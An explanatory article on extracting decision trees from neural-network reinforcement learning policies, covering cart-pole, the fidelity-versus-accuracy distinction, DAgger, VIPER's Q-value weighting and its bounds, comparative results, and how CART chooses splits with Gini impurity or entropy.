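# Decision trees as explanations of reinforcement learning policies

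## What does it mean to explain a policy with a decision tree?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The trained agent is usually a neural network, which consists of thousands or millions of numbers with no readable description of what it will do. A decision tree is much easier to read because it is a nested series of if-then tests that ends in an answer. Researchers can train a tree to imitate the network and then offer the tree's branches as an explanation of how the network behaves. Some also discard the network and let the tree act in its place. The methods for both uses are similar, but a tree that works well for one can be useless for the other.

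### Cart-pole and the basic terms

The standard small example is cart-pole, a balancing problem that Barto, Sutton and Anderson described in 1983. A pole is hinged on top of a cart that runs on a frictionless track. At every time step, the agent must push the cart left or right with a fixed force. These rules come from *Cart Pole*, a page in the manual for Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments.

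The **state** is what the agent observes at a given moment, here four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Negative values mean left and positive values mean right. The **action** is one of the two pushes. The **reward** is +1 for every step. An episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees (about 0.21 radians), when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The **return** is the total reward over an episode, so in cart-pole it is the number of steps the agent lasted. Many training algorithms also shrink later rewards, multiplying a reward *k* steps ahead by γ^*k*, where γ is typically 0.99.

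A **policy**, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. To compare actions one needs the **Q-value**, which is the return to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)) ]

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next state and E is the average over whatever is random. Under a competent policy, when the pole is almost upright over a centred cart, a push either way does little harm, so the two Q-values are nearly equal. If the pole leans 11 degrees to the right and is still turning right, a push to the left will end the episode within a few steps, while a push to the right may still keep the pole from falling, so the Q-values differ greatly.

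### A tree for cart-pole

A tree of three tests can state a whole cart-pole policy:

```
pole angular velocity ≤ 0 ?
├── yes: pole angle ≤ 0.02 ?
│        ├── yes: push left
│        └── no:  push right
└── no:  pole angle ≤ -0.02 ?
         ├── yes: push left
         └── no:  push right
```

The thresholds are round numbers for illustration, but the tree's shape is realistic. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) trained a cart-pole tree with only four leaves that achieved a near-optimal return. Pushing left when the pole leans left drives the cart back under the pole and swings the pole to the right. The two angle thresholds differ because a pole already swinging left has to be slowed slightly before it reaches the vertical.

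A reader starts at the top of the tree and answers each question in turn. Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* gives a sample starting state: cart position 0.012, cart velocity −0.010, pole angle 0.023, angular velocity 0.015. The angular velocity is above 0, so the answer to the top question is no. The pole angle is not below −0.02, so the next answer is also no, and the action is a push to the right, chosen without using the cart's position or velocity.

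The top test is the **root**. Each test is a **split** because it divides the states that reach it into two groups. Each end point with an action is a **leaf**. A **branch** is the sequence of tests from the root to one leaf. **Depth** is the number of tests on the longest branch, here two. **Size** is the number of nodes in the whole tree, here seven (three splits and four leaves).

Every split above compares one variable with one threshold, which makes it an *axis-aligned* split. It follows that each leaf is a box in the space of states, a point that Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, build into their training method. At the root each variable may lie anywhere between its lowest and highest possible value. Each test then tightens one bound on one variable. By the time a state reaches a leaf, the branch has fixed a lower and an upper limit for every variable:

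leaf = { s : lᵢ < sᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every variable i }

The sample state fell in the box where angular velocity is above 0, angle is above −0.02, and cart position and velocity can take any value. A box in two variables is a rectangle. This one has four variables, so we can't picture it, but we can still write down its limits.

A **decision region** is a set of states in which the policy takes the same action. The push-left region of the example consists of two boxes side by side, with a step in its edge where the angular velocity changes sign. A network's regions need not have square corners. In *From Explainability to Interpretability*, Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) derived weighted sums of all four variables from trained cart-pole networks. The sign of the sum determines the direction of the push, and these sums balanced the pole about as well as the networks did. A region defined by such a sum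 has a slanted edge, which a tree with axis-aligned splits can only approximate with a staircase of boxes.

### Why the network is hard to read, and what people want to know

Vos and Verwer's comparison networks are small by current standards, with two layers of 64 units each. For cart-pole, such a network still has 4,610 adjustable numbers, and the action chosen in any one state depends on nearly all of them. No single weight represents "the pole leans left". Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, described in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), because actions have delayed consequences and affect which states the agent meets next. A push that looks wrong by itself may make a recovery possible ten steps later.

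People usually want an explanation of such a policy for a practical purpose, such as predicting what the agent will do. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) gave 15 people a cart-pole tree, a decision list (a tree in which one outcome of every test leads straight to an action) and a network with its weights simplified to make the arithmetic manageable. Participants used each one to work out the action in five states. They were faster with the tree and the list, and rated both as more usable. When they later saw the full network, they consistently said they would have given up on it. Researchers call the ease of working out by hand what a model will do its *simulatability*. The trees in this experiment were themselves the policies, though. Predicting a network from a tree that imitates it is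 riskier, because the tree's action may differ from the network's.

An explanation can also expose faults. *Interpretable Machine Learning* plots one of the cart-pole trees from Silva and colleagues and notes that the policy is not left-right symmetric, although the physics of the task is. This doesn't prove a defect, since many reasonable policies are asymmetric, but it shows an engineer where to look. The same work gives a more serious example, in which a household robot damages something while helping an elderly person. Whoever corrects the robot needs to know what led it to that action.

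A decision tree can also help with checking safety. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the agent ever pushes right while the pole leans clearly to the left. In the example tree, only two leaves push right, and both require an angle above −0.02, so the agent never does this in any possible state. Testing a network one state at a time cannot give that assurance. Many other explanation methods do not give it either, because they score how much each variable mattered in one particular state. Li and colleagues point out that such local explanations do not let a user reproduce or predict the agent's behaviour in general.

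### From TREPAN to reinforcement learning

Fitting a tree to a trained network is an older idea than deep learning. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm for networks that sort examples into classes, such as patients with and without heart disease. TREPAN treats the network as a black box, using only its outputs for chosen inputs. An ordinary tree-growing algorithm runs short of data near the bottom of the tree, since each split divides the remaining examples. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that satisfy all the tests so far and using the network to label them.

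Craven and Shavlik capped their trees at 15 splits to keep them readable. They reported both *accuracy* (the share of test cases the tree gets right) and *fidelity* (the share on which the tree and the network agree). On the heart-disease data, the network was right 84.5% of the time, the TREPAN tree 81.8%, and a tree grown directly from the data with a standard algorithm 71.0%. The TREPAN tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of cases.

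In an early application to reinforcement learning, Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, used TREPAN on a network that Crites and Barto had trained for 60,000 simulated hours to control elevators in a ten-storey building with four cars. The network decided whether a car should stop or continue based on 31 inputs, such as which call buttons people had pressed and how long ago. It outperformed the best hand-designed controllers, so its policy was worth understanding.

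Other methods did not use a network. McCallum's U-Tree (1997) grew a tree while the agent was learning, and split a leaf whenever the agent's experience suggested that two leaves would represent the Q-values better. After deep networks took over the field, researchers returned to imitation, most notably with VIPER (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018). The network being imitated is called the **teacher**, and training a simpler model to imitate it is called **policy extraction**. The more recent *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) is about ways to prune tree policies.

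### Describing a network or replacing it

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, showed that TREPAN's two scores, fidelity and accuracy, conflict. When the network gets a new case wrong, the extracted rules lose accuracy if they repeat the error and fidelity if they correct it. The conflict disappears only if the network makes no mistakes. Zhou concluded that researchers had been mixing up two goals, and that those who want to understand the network should measure only fidelity, while those who use it just to get an accurate, readable model should measure only accuracy.

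*Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (Bewley, 2020) extends the argument to agents, where it gets harder. Cart-pole has no list of the correct push for each state, so the return has to stand in for accuracy. Small disagreements between the tree and its teacher also accumulate, because one different push leads to a different next state, and after enough of them the tree may reach states the teacher never encountered. Two policies can also earn the same return with different actions.

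A cart-pole network might balance the pole well but let the cart drift left until it runs off the track at step 400. A tree meant to *describe* this network must let the cart drift left too, because a tree that lasted all 500 steps would hide the flaw an engineer most needs to see. A tree meant to *replace* the network should last all 500 steps and be short enough to read, whether or not it agrees with the network.

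Published results show that a tree's agreement with a policy can differ widely from its performance at the task. Bewley reports an earlier experiment with trees that imitated car-driving policies. The largest matched more than 99.9% of the actions in unseen test data, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes. In cart-pole, Silva and colleagues fitted an ordinary tree to the recorded choices of their best agent, and it earned an average return of 66 out of 500. This is too low for the tree to replace the agent, but the tree might still describe the agent well, since a few disagreements at critical moments could be enough to drop the pole. In Vos and Verwer's cart-pole runs, trees that VIPER extracted averaged 367 while their teachers averaged 306. With three runs each and a wide spread, this difference may be chance. If it is real, the trees perform better than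 their teachers because they act differently, which may make them less accurate descriptions.

Bewley and Zhou both hold that there is no coherent halfway position. This seems slightly too strict, since a company that has tested a network for years might well want a replacement that behaves like it. But the company would still have to decide which to prioritize when imitation and performance conflict.

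A decision tree can replace a network as the policy or describe what the network does, and which use is better is disputed. *Interpretable Machine Learning* favours policies that are readable in themselves, arguing that after-the-fact explanations are often incorrect or incomplete. But a small tree may not perform well enough, in which case the network remains the policy and a tree can only describe it. The field's vocabulary follows this distinction. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2024) reserves *interpretability* for a property of the model itself and *explainability* for an operation performed afterwards. Both kinds of tree can be learned from a teacher, so the training method does not show which kind a researcher wants.

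How to judge a tree also depends on whether it replaces the network or describes it. In both cases, it matters how the algorithm picks the splits and how many tests a person can follow. Fidelity matters above all for a tree that describes a network, as does whether a threshold marks a place where the agent really changes its behaviour. In a replacement, behaviour changes at a threshold wherever the actions on its two sides differ, because the tree is the agent, though the threshold may still correspond to nothing important in the task. The tests along a replacement's branch are also the computation that produced the action. A network reaches its action another way, so a branch of a tree describing it is at best a summary of the outcome. Pruning can lower a replacement's return or a description's agreement with the network. Topin and colleagues observe that extracted trees can grow large because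 of unnecessary intricacies in the teacher's policy. A replacement can drop those intricacies, but a description that leaves them out no longer quite describes that network.

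## How does VIPER turn a neural network into a tree?

The simplest way to extract a tree is to let the teacher network play, record each state it meets and the action it takes there, and give the records to an ordinary tree-growing algorithm. This method, called *behaviour cloning*, treats policy extraction as a classification problem, with states as inputs and actions as labels, and it often produces trees that act badly. VIPER is a popular attempt to do better. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) designed it in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* to produce trees that could replace the network and whose behaviour a computer could check mathematically. Several of its steps therefore make less sense for a tree that only describes the network.

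### Why copying the teacher's episodes fails

A good cart-pole network rarely lets the pole lean 8 degrees, so its episodes contain few examples of recovering from that angle. If a tree trained on those episodes makes errors that tilt the pole that far, it has little relevant training and is likely to err again.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Suppose the learner disagrees with the teacher in a share ε of the states that the teacher visits, an episode lasts T steps, and no step can cost more than 1. Then

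return lost ≤ T²ε

The loss can grow with T² because the learner has T chances to make its first error, and that error can spoil up to T later steps. In cart-pole, where T = 500, a tree that agrees with its teacher 99.9% of the time could lose 250 steps in the worst case, half of a perfect score. In some problems, the loss does grow with T². Such compounding errors may explain why the tree that Silva and colleagues fitted to their best agent's recorded choices lasted only 66 steps.

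More records of the same kind don't help. In one experiment by Ross and colleagues, a human steered a kart around a floating track, and a simple linear controller learned from this to steer using the screen image. Extra laps of human driving did not reduce the controller's falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In another experiment, a learner was trained on the play of a near-perfect planning program in Super Mario Bros. The program always jumped well before an obstacle, so the learner had no example of Mario standing right up against one, and it stayed stuck when it got there. Neither learner was a tree, but a tree trained on the same data would have lacked the same examples.

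These problems are not a reason to avoid behaviour cloning if the tree only describes the network. Such a tree never acts, so its errors don't affect which states come next, and the network's own episodes contain the states that the network meets in use. The problems arise when the tree takes control, or when somebody uses it to predict what the network would do in situations that those episodes did not include.

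### DAgger: the tree acts and the teacher corrects

Ross and colleagues proposed a fix called DAgger (*dataset aggregation*). The first round is behaviour cloning. In the second round, the learner plays, and the teacher labels every state the learner reaches with the action the teacher would have taken there. DAgger adds these records to the old ones and fits a new learner to all of them, which then plays the next round. If the learner keeps letting the pole lean 8 degrees, the data soon contain many examples of the teacher's actions for a pole at 8 degrees.

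In the kart game, the DAgger controller stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros. it learned to get unstuck, because it had been stuck in earlier rounds and the planner had labelled those moments.

The algorithm can also let the teacher make some of the moves in later rounds. The plain version, in which the teacher plays only in round one, often worked best. In Mario, halving the teacher's share of the moves each round worked slightly better. Mario travelled 3,030 units per stage on average, against 2,980 with the plain version, possibly because the plain version's early learners had filled the data with records of him stuck in one place.

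DAgger needs a teacher that can give an action for any state, including states the teacher would never enter on its own. Unlike a human driver, a neural network can do this instantly and for as many states as needed. But the actions it gives may be poor in states far from those it trained on, and the tree will copy those actions too.

The bound for DAgger is

return lost ≤ u T ε_N + O(1)

Here ε_N is the share of the data from all N rounds on which the best available learner disagrees with the teacher, and O(1) is an amount that does not grow with T. *u* is the largest loss that a single wrong action can cause if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. When the teacher can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. But u can be as large as T when the teacher can't undo a mistake, such as a wrong push that ends the episode when the pole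 is at 11 degrees. The bound is then no better than the one for behaviour cloning.

### VIPER line by line

Bastani and colleagues noticed that DAgger ignores something the teacher often knows. Many networks compute a Q-value for every action, which shows how much is at stake in each state. VIPER is DAgger with this information added and with a decision tree as the learner:

```
data  ← empty
tree0 ← the teacher
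for i = 1 to N:
    play M episodes with tree(i-1)                     sample
    pair each state with the teacher's action          label
    add the pairs to data                              aggregate
    draw a new set from data, favouring states
        with a large V(s) - min Q(s,a)                 resample
    tree(i) ← CART(new set)                            fit
return the best of the N trees
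```

VIPER takes its sampling, labeling and aggregation steps from DAgger. The teacher plays the first batch of episodes, and the latest tree plays each batch after that. For Atari Pong, VIPER ran 80 rounds of 10 episodes each.

**Resample.** V(s) is the return that the teacher expects from state *s* when it follows its own policy, and min Q(s,a) is the return after the worst possible action. The difference,

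w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s,a)

is the most that one wrong action can cost in that state. Take cart-pole with γ = 0.99 and some invented but plausible numbers. With the pole upright, the two pushes might have Q-values of 99.0 and 98.8, so w is 0.2. With the pole at 11 degrees and still falling, they might be 95 and 3, so w is 92. VIPER then draws the record of the falling pole 460 times as often as the record of the upright one. The authors call a state *critical* if a wrong action there forfeits all later reward.

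VIPER fits the tree with CART, the standard tree-growing algorithm, which chooses each split to separate the action labels as well as it can. CART needs no modification, because critical states appear repeatedly in the resampled data, so an error on one counts many times. An independent reproduction, published online under the same title as the original, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, skips the resampling and passes the weights directly to the fitting routine, which has the same effect on average.

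The last of the N trees may not be the best, so VIPER compares them all. The reproduction lets each tree play and keeps the one with the highest average return. Somebody who wanted a description of the network would instead keep the tree with the highest fidelity, and would probably drop the resampling too. Resampling makes CART use its limited splits where w is large and leave disagreements where w is small, so the tree may mispredict the network's action most of the time if little is usually at stake.

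The weight also exaggerates some errors. A tree that takes action *a* loses V(s) − Q(s,a), but VIPER weights every disagreement in a state by the loss from the worst action. In cart-pole this makes no difference, because there are only two actions and the wrong one is always the worst. In Pong the paddle can move up, move down or stay. When the teacher would move up, staying put may do little harm, even where moving down would lose the point.

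### Teachers without Q-values

Many networks come from policy-gradient training, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and produces no Q-values. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the most common such method. For these teachers Bastani and colleagues substitute

Q(s,a) = log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the teacher takes action *a* in state *s*. The justification comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a variant that rewards an agent for keeping its choices random as well as for its score. There, the best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to exp Q(s,a). Taking logarithms gives

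log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − log Σ_b exp Q(s,b)

The last term is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when VIPER subtracts the worst action's value from the chosen action's value. If the teacher pushes left with probability 0.55 and right with 0.45, the weight is log(0.55/0.45), about 0.2. If the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001, the weight is about 6.9.

An ordinary PPO teacher does not satisfy the assumption exactly, so the stand-in measures the teacher's confidence more than how much the choice of action matters. A network can be almost certain about a push that hardly matters, perhaps because training made it increasingly decisive in every state. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) uses another substitute for a PPO teacher, the margin between the two highest logits (the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities). This margin equals the log-probability weight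 when there are two actions. With more actions, it measures the gap between the highest-scoring action and the second-highest, whereas VIPER measures the gap between the best action and the worst. The paper calls its version VIPER but says that it is not a literal reproduction.

### The bound for Q-DAgger

The theory in the paper concerns Q-DAgger, which is DAgger with the weight w(s) and any suitable learner. VIPER is the version with trees. When the learner takes action a in state s, its loss is V(s) − Q(s,a), the difference between the expected return if the teacher plays on from s and the expected return if the learner makes one move first. These losses telescope when added up over an episode, and their total, averaged over episodes, is exactly the return that the learner loses relative to the teacher. Since w(s) is never smaller than the true loss in a state, keeping the weighted error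 low also keeps the lost return low.

| Method | Return lost is at most | What ε measures |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | T²ε | disagreements on the teacher's states |
| DAgger | u T ε_N + O(1) | disagreements on the states from all rounds |
| Q-DAgger | T ε_N + Õ(1) | the same, with each disagreement multiplied by w(s) |

(Õ(1) is like O(1) but ignores slowly growing logarithmic factors.) In the Q-DAgger bound, the weights inside ε_N replace the factor u. This improves on DAgger's bound because each error is multiplied by the most a wrong action could lose in that state, rather than in any state. Suppose a cart-pole learner errs in one state out of 1,000, and only when the pole is nearly upright and a wrong push loses at most 2 steps. Leaving aside the small extra terms, Q-DAgger's bound is 500 × 0.001 × 2, or one step. DAgger's bound is still 250 steps, because a wrong push in some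 other states would lose 500.

The Q-DAgger bound holds with high probability if the number of rounds grows with the square of both the episode length and the largest weight. For long episodes, this requires far more than the 80 rounds VIPER ran in Pong.

### A policy that agrees more and earns less

Bastani and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small artificial problem. In one version, an agent starts at square 0 of a corridor whose squares run from −9 to 9. Reaching square 9 earns a reward of 29.5 and ends the episode. A side door at square −8 leads down to a reward of 30, while square −9 is a dead end worth nothing. The agent has 30 steps, so it can turn around anywhere short of the two ends and still reach the door.

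The teacher walks left to square −8 and goes down. Suppose the learner can represent only two policies, "always left" and "always right".

Always-left and always-right each make ten moves. Always-left disagrees with the teacher once, when it walks past the door, and earns 0. Always-right disagrees nine times, because the teacher would turn back at every square up to the eighth, but it earns 29.5. Counting disagreements ranks always-left higher, whereas the loss V(s) − Q(s,a) ranks always-right higher, because always-left loses 30 at the door. Always-right loses only 0.5, on its ninth disagreement, since until then it still has time to turn around. In a longer corridor, always-left would agree with the teacher even more often and still earn nothing.

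Always-left is the better description of this teacher by the usual measure, fidelity, because it chooses the same action in 90% of the states the teacher visits, but it is worthless as a replacement for the teacher.

The example supports the exact loss better than it supports the weight that VIPER computes. The problem has three actions in every square, and an agent that tries an unavailable move goes straight to the end with nothing. The worst action therefore loses the full 30 in every square from −8 to 8, so w(s) is always 30. With this weight, always-left has a loss of 30 for its single error and always-right has a loss of 270 for its nine, which is the wrong order again. If the minimum covered only the moves available in each square, the losses would be 30 and 0.5. The weight therefore works best when no action is disastrous everywhere, which is true of cart-pole but may not be true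 of other tasks.

### Why the guarantee does not cover trees

Both DAgger's bound and Q-DAgger's assume that the learner's loss is *convex* in its adjustable numbers. Roughly, this means that averaging two settings of those numbers never gives a higher loss than the average of their two losses. Convexity allows a proof that refitting to all past data will do nearly as well over time as the best fixed setting. Some linear models have this property, but decision trees don't. The questions "is the angle below 0.02?" and "is the velocity below 0?" can't be blended, and moving a threshold slightly either changes nothing or flips the action for a whole group of states at once.

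Bastani and colleagues acknowledge this and call their use of CART a heuristic. CART also picks one split at a time, so it may miss the best tree of a given size. No theorem therefore bounds how much return a VIPER tree loses, and the case for VIPER depends on experiments.

### Tree sizes in Pong and half-cheetah

The main experiment uses Atari Pong, a table-tennis game in which the score after 21 points runs from −21 to 21. The teacher was a deep Q-network that plays perfectly from screen images. The tree instead received symbolic variables: the ball's horizontal and vertical position and velocity, and the paddle's position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration). The number of variables is reported as seven, though this list contains eight. The tree therefore imitates a network with different inputs, and it tests quantities that the network could only have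 computed from pixels and may not have computed at all.

The authors grew trees with maximum depths from 4 to 16 and looked for the smallest one that reached a given score:

| Score in Pong | Nodes, VIPER | Nodes, DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER's trees are 4 to 27 times smaller than DAgger's. The authors think this is probably because VIPER concentrates on critical states. That fits the game, because almost any move will do while the ball flies away from the paddle, yet a DAgger tree still uses splits to copy the teacher's moves there. Both methods need a much larger tree to gain the last point of reward. Going from 20 to 21 takes VIPER from 127 nodes to 769, of which 385 are leaves. A computer can check a tree of this size, but it is too large for anyone to read as a whole.

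Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, is harder because its actions are continuous forces at the joints. Each leaf has to output numbers instead of a choice from a short list. The extracted tree had 9,757 nodes, nearly 5,000 of them leaves, and its return was 4,014, or 96% of the network's 4,189.

### How much does the weighting help?

Later experiments support DAgger's loop more firmly than VIPER's weighting. In the online reproduction, the weighting improved the trees for cart-pole and for a one-player version of Pong. But in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found that, for a given number of nodes, trees trained with the weighting (Q-DAgger) and without it (DAgger) scored about the same on average in the original Atari Pong. They suggest as possible reasons that the teacher's Q-values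 may have been poor estimates, that their trees could test differences between two variables, and that they limited the number of leaves, whereas VIPER limited depth. Their Pong teacher was a PPO network, which doesn't learn Q-values, so the weights had to be computed from log-probabilities instead. The result is therefore evidence against that substitute at least as much as against the weighting.

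Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, compared VIPER with DAgger-style trees at two depths small enough to be of interest to a reader. The figures are average returns over 25 trials:

| Task | Network | DAgger, depth 5 | VIPER, depth 5 | DAgger, depth 8 | VIPER, depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 446 | 457 | 476 | 480 |
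| Acrobot | −72 | −97 | −77 | −75 | −75 |
| Lunar Lander | 241 | −197 | −200 | −150 | −169 |

Marton and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they had no obvious reason to favour DAgger over VIPER. VIPER's weighting helps at depth 5 in Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a two-link arm, and makes little difference in cart-pole. In Lunar Lander, where the task is to land a spacecraft softly and a score of 200 counts as success, both kinds of tree crash, although the network lands well. Marton and colleagues also point out that the original VIPER paper got its perfect cart-pole score on an easier version of the task, with 200 steps instead of 500 and less randomness.

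VIPER's scores vary widely between implementations. In Lunar Lander, it scores 164 in *DiPRL* (2026), far better than the −169 above, while the network scores 283. In DoorKey, a grid world in which the agent must fetch a key to open a door, VIPER does worse in *DiPRL*, scoring 0.55 against 0.96 in the comparison by Marton and colleagues. Differences in tree size and input variables are likely causes. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* fits its DoorKey trees twice, once with positions relative to the agent and once with absolute coordinates, to separate the effect of the inputs from that of the algorithm.

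Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They wrote behaviour cloning, DAgger and Q-DAgger as one algorithm with two settings. A single round gives behaviour cloning, several rounds give DAgger, and switching on the weights gives Q-DAgger. They extracted about 40,000 policies from existing networks. Behaviour cloning did clearly worse than DAgger on classic control tasks, such as cart-pole, and on simulated robots. The extracted policies almost always matched their teachers on the classic tasks. DAgger did best on the robots and Q-DAgger did best on Atari games, but on average the extracted policies did not match their teachers in either group.

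These results are averages over trees, linear formulas and small networks. Kohler and colleagues also did not test every method with the same teachers. Q-DAgger needs Q-values and a finite list of actions, so they could not use it on the robots, and on the classic tasks they used it with only one of the two types of teacher. Q-DAgger's lead on Atari is based on five repetitions per method. Results across many tasks support letting the learner act and having the teacher correct it, but the benefit of weighting by Q-values seems to depend on the task and on how good the Q-values are.

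Neither method solves a problem that arises when the tree has to be small. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, computed the best possible tree of a given size for a set of small tasks and found that VIPER's trees performed worse. The teacher's policy may be too complicated to copy with seven splits, yet VIPER still trains the tree to copy it, even if a simpler policy would earn nearly as much reward. The tree also uses splits on states that it never reaches when it follows its own policy. The accumulated data probably make this worse, because they still include the states that the poor trees of early rounds reached.

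### Variants and uses since 2018

One variant, MoËT, trains several trees for different regions of the state space and combines their outputs. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that MoËT beats VIPER in fidelity and return. In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) judged the improvement too small to justify a policy that is harder to read.

IVIPER and MAVIPER extend VIPER to several agents acting at once. IVIPER, the simpler one, extracts one tree per agent and treats the other agents' networks as part of the environment. Each tree therefore learns to cooperate with networks, although in use its partners will be imperfect trees. MAVIPER grows all the trees together, one level at a time. Before choosing a split for one agent, it predicts what the other agents' finished trees would do and discards records on which too few of the trees would choose the right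 action. It also changes the weight given to each state, averaging over the other agents' possible actions, so that a state counts as critical only if this agent's choice matters whatever the others do.

Milani and colleagues limited the trees to a depth of 6. When a single MAVIPER tree replaced one network in a team, the team kept more than 75% of its performance in all three test games. Growing trees together helped most in a game where two defenders must cover two targets while an adversary tries to guess which target is real. With trees of depth 4, MAVIPER's defenders succeeded 77% of the time against a range of opponents, compared with 33% for IVIPER's. Judging from the trees, the likely reason is that each MAVIPER defender mostly tested its position relative to a different target, so the pair split up. Both IVIPER defenders mostly focused on the real target, which left the other one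 open and made the real one easier to guess.

Some recent work does not use VIPER's loop. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits CART to 100,000 recorded state–action pairs for each agent, with 50 input variables, so that software can check the resulting trees. It also counts which variables the splits test most often and presents the count as an audit trail for the controller's behaviour. The distance to the nearest target ranks first, at 18%. These trees have about 1,800 splits per agent at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20.

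## How do Gini impurity and entropy choose the splits?

VIPER selects the states the tree learns from, and CART (*classification and regression trees*) chooses the tests in the tree. Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone published CART in 1984. At every node, it tries all the tests it can make from one variable and one threshold, and keeps the one that best separates the actions. It measures how mixed the actions are in each group of states with a formula, usually Gini impurity or entropy. Changing the formula can put a different variable at the top of the tree, even though the network is the same.

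### Measuring how mixed a node is

Let p_k be the share of the states at a node that have action *k* as their label. Then

Gini impurity = 1 − Σ p_k²

entropy = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Gini impurity is the chance that two states drawn at random from the node, with the first put back before the second draw, have different actions. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record the action of a random state from the node, using the most efficient code. Both are 0 when all the states in the node have the same action and highest when every action is equally common. With two actions, the maximum is 0.5 for Gini impurity and 1 for entropy.

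A split divides the *n* states at a node into groups of n₁ and n₂ states. Breiman (1996), in *Some Properties of Splitting Criteria*, writes the value of the split as the drop in impurity, with each group counted in proportion to its size:

decrease = I(node) − (n₁/n) I(group 1) − (n₂/n) I(group 2)

Here I is either Gini impurity or entropy. CART picks the split with the largest decrease in I. When I is entropy, this decrease is also called the *information gain*.

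*Penalized Split Criteria for Interpretable Trees* (2013) explains that a simpler criterion, counting the states that would get the wrong action if each group became a leaf, misses some useful splits. Suppose a node has 60 states where the teacher pushes left and 40 where it pushes right. A split puts 20 of the left states in one group and the other 80 states in the second. The error count is 40 both before and after, so it shows no improvement. But the 20 states in the first group need no further splitting, and Gini impurity reflects this progress by falling from 0.48 to 0.40.

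### The search through variables and thresholds

For each variable, CART sorts the states at the node and considers a threshold halfway between each pair of neighbouring values. *Selective Inference for CART with Binary Outcomes* (2026) gives the number of candidate splits as d(n − 2m + 1) for *n* states and *d* variables, if no values repeat and each group must keep at least *m* states. A cart-pole node with 100 states and four variables therefore has 396 candidate splits if a group may contain a single state, and 364 if it must contain at least five. CART computes the decrease in impurity for each candidate, makes the split with the largest decrease, and repeats the search in each group using only that group's states.

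Many of these candidates can never be the best split. Codrington and Brodley (1997) prove in *On the Qualitative Behavior of Impurity-Based Splitting Rules I* that with Gini impurity or entropy, the best threshold on a variable always lies between neighbouring states with different actions. If the teacher pushed left at an angle of 0.01 and right at the next sampled angle, 0.03, the tree's threshold would be 0.02, even though the sample has no states between them.

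The search is *greedy*, meaning that CART takes the best split at each step and never goes back to change it. *Decision Trees*, in the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, explains that practical programs search this way because finding the best whole tree is an NP-complete problem. Greedy search fails when two variables matter only in combination. For example, a teacher might push right whenever the pole angle and the cart position have the same sign, and left otherwise. If the sampled states are spread evenly over the four combinations of signs, any test of one variable leaves both groups half left and half right, so no first split decreases the impurity. Three splits would reproduce the policy exactly, but CART cannot use the decrease in impurity to identify the right first one.

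Both measures also favour variables that offer many thresholds. *Splitting Choice and Computational Complexity Analysis of Decision Trees* considers a variable that has nothing to do with the labels. If each threshold has a chance *p* of looking informative by luck, a variable with *v* distinct values has a chance of

1 − (1 − p)^(v−1)

of offering at least one such threshold. With p = 0.01, that is 1% for a yes-or-no variable such as "is the agent holding the key?" and 63% for a distance with 100 different values. The formula treats the thresholds as independent, which exaggerates the gap, because neighbouring thresholds divide the states in almost the same way. Still, in a task that mixes switches with measurements, an irrelevant measurement has more chances to get into the tree than an irrelevant switch.

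### When CART stops, and how it prunes

CART stops splitting a group when all its states have the same action. Users usually add limits, such as a maximum depth or a minimum number of states in each leaf. Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) set no such limits in *1–2–3–Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* and let their policy trees grow until no further split was possible. Their data combined policies for several sizes of the same problem, so one state could appear with two different actions. No test can separate identical states, so leaves with conflicting actions used the most common one.

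The effect of a minimum leaf size also depends on whether VIPER's weighting is applied by resampling states or by giving them weights. The two are equivalent for impurity, but scikit-learn's minimum counts rows of data and ignores weights. If the minimum is five, a critical state that VIPER has drawn 20 times can have its own leaf, but the same state with a weight of 20 is a single row and must be grouped with at least four other rows.

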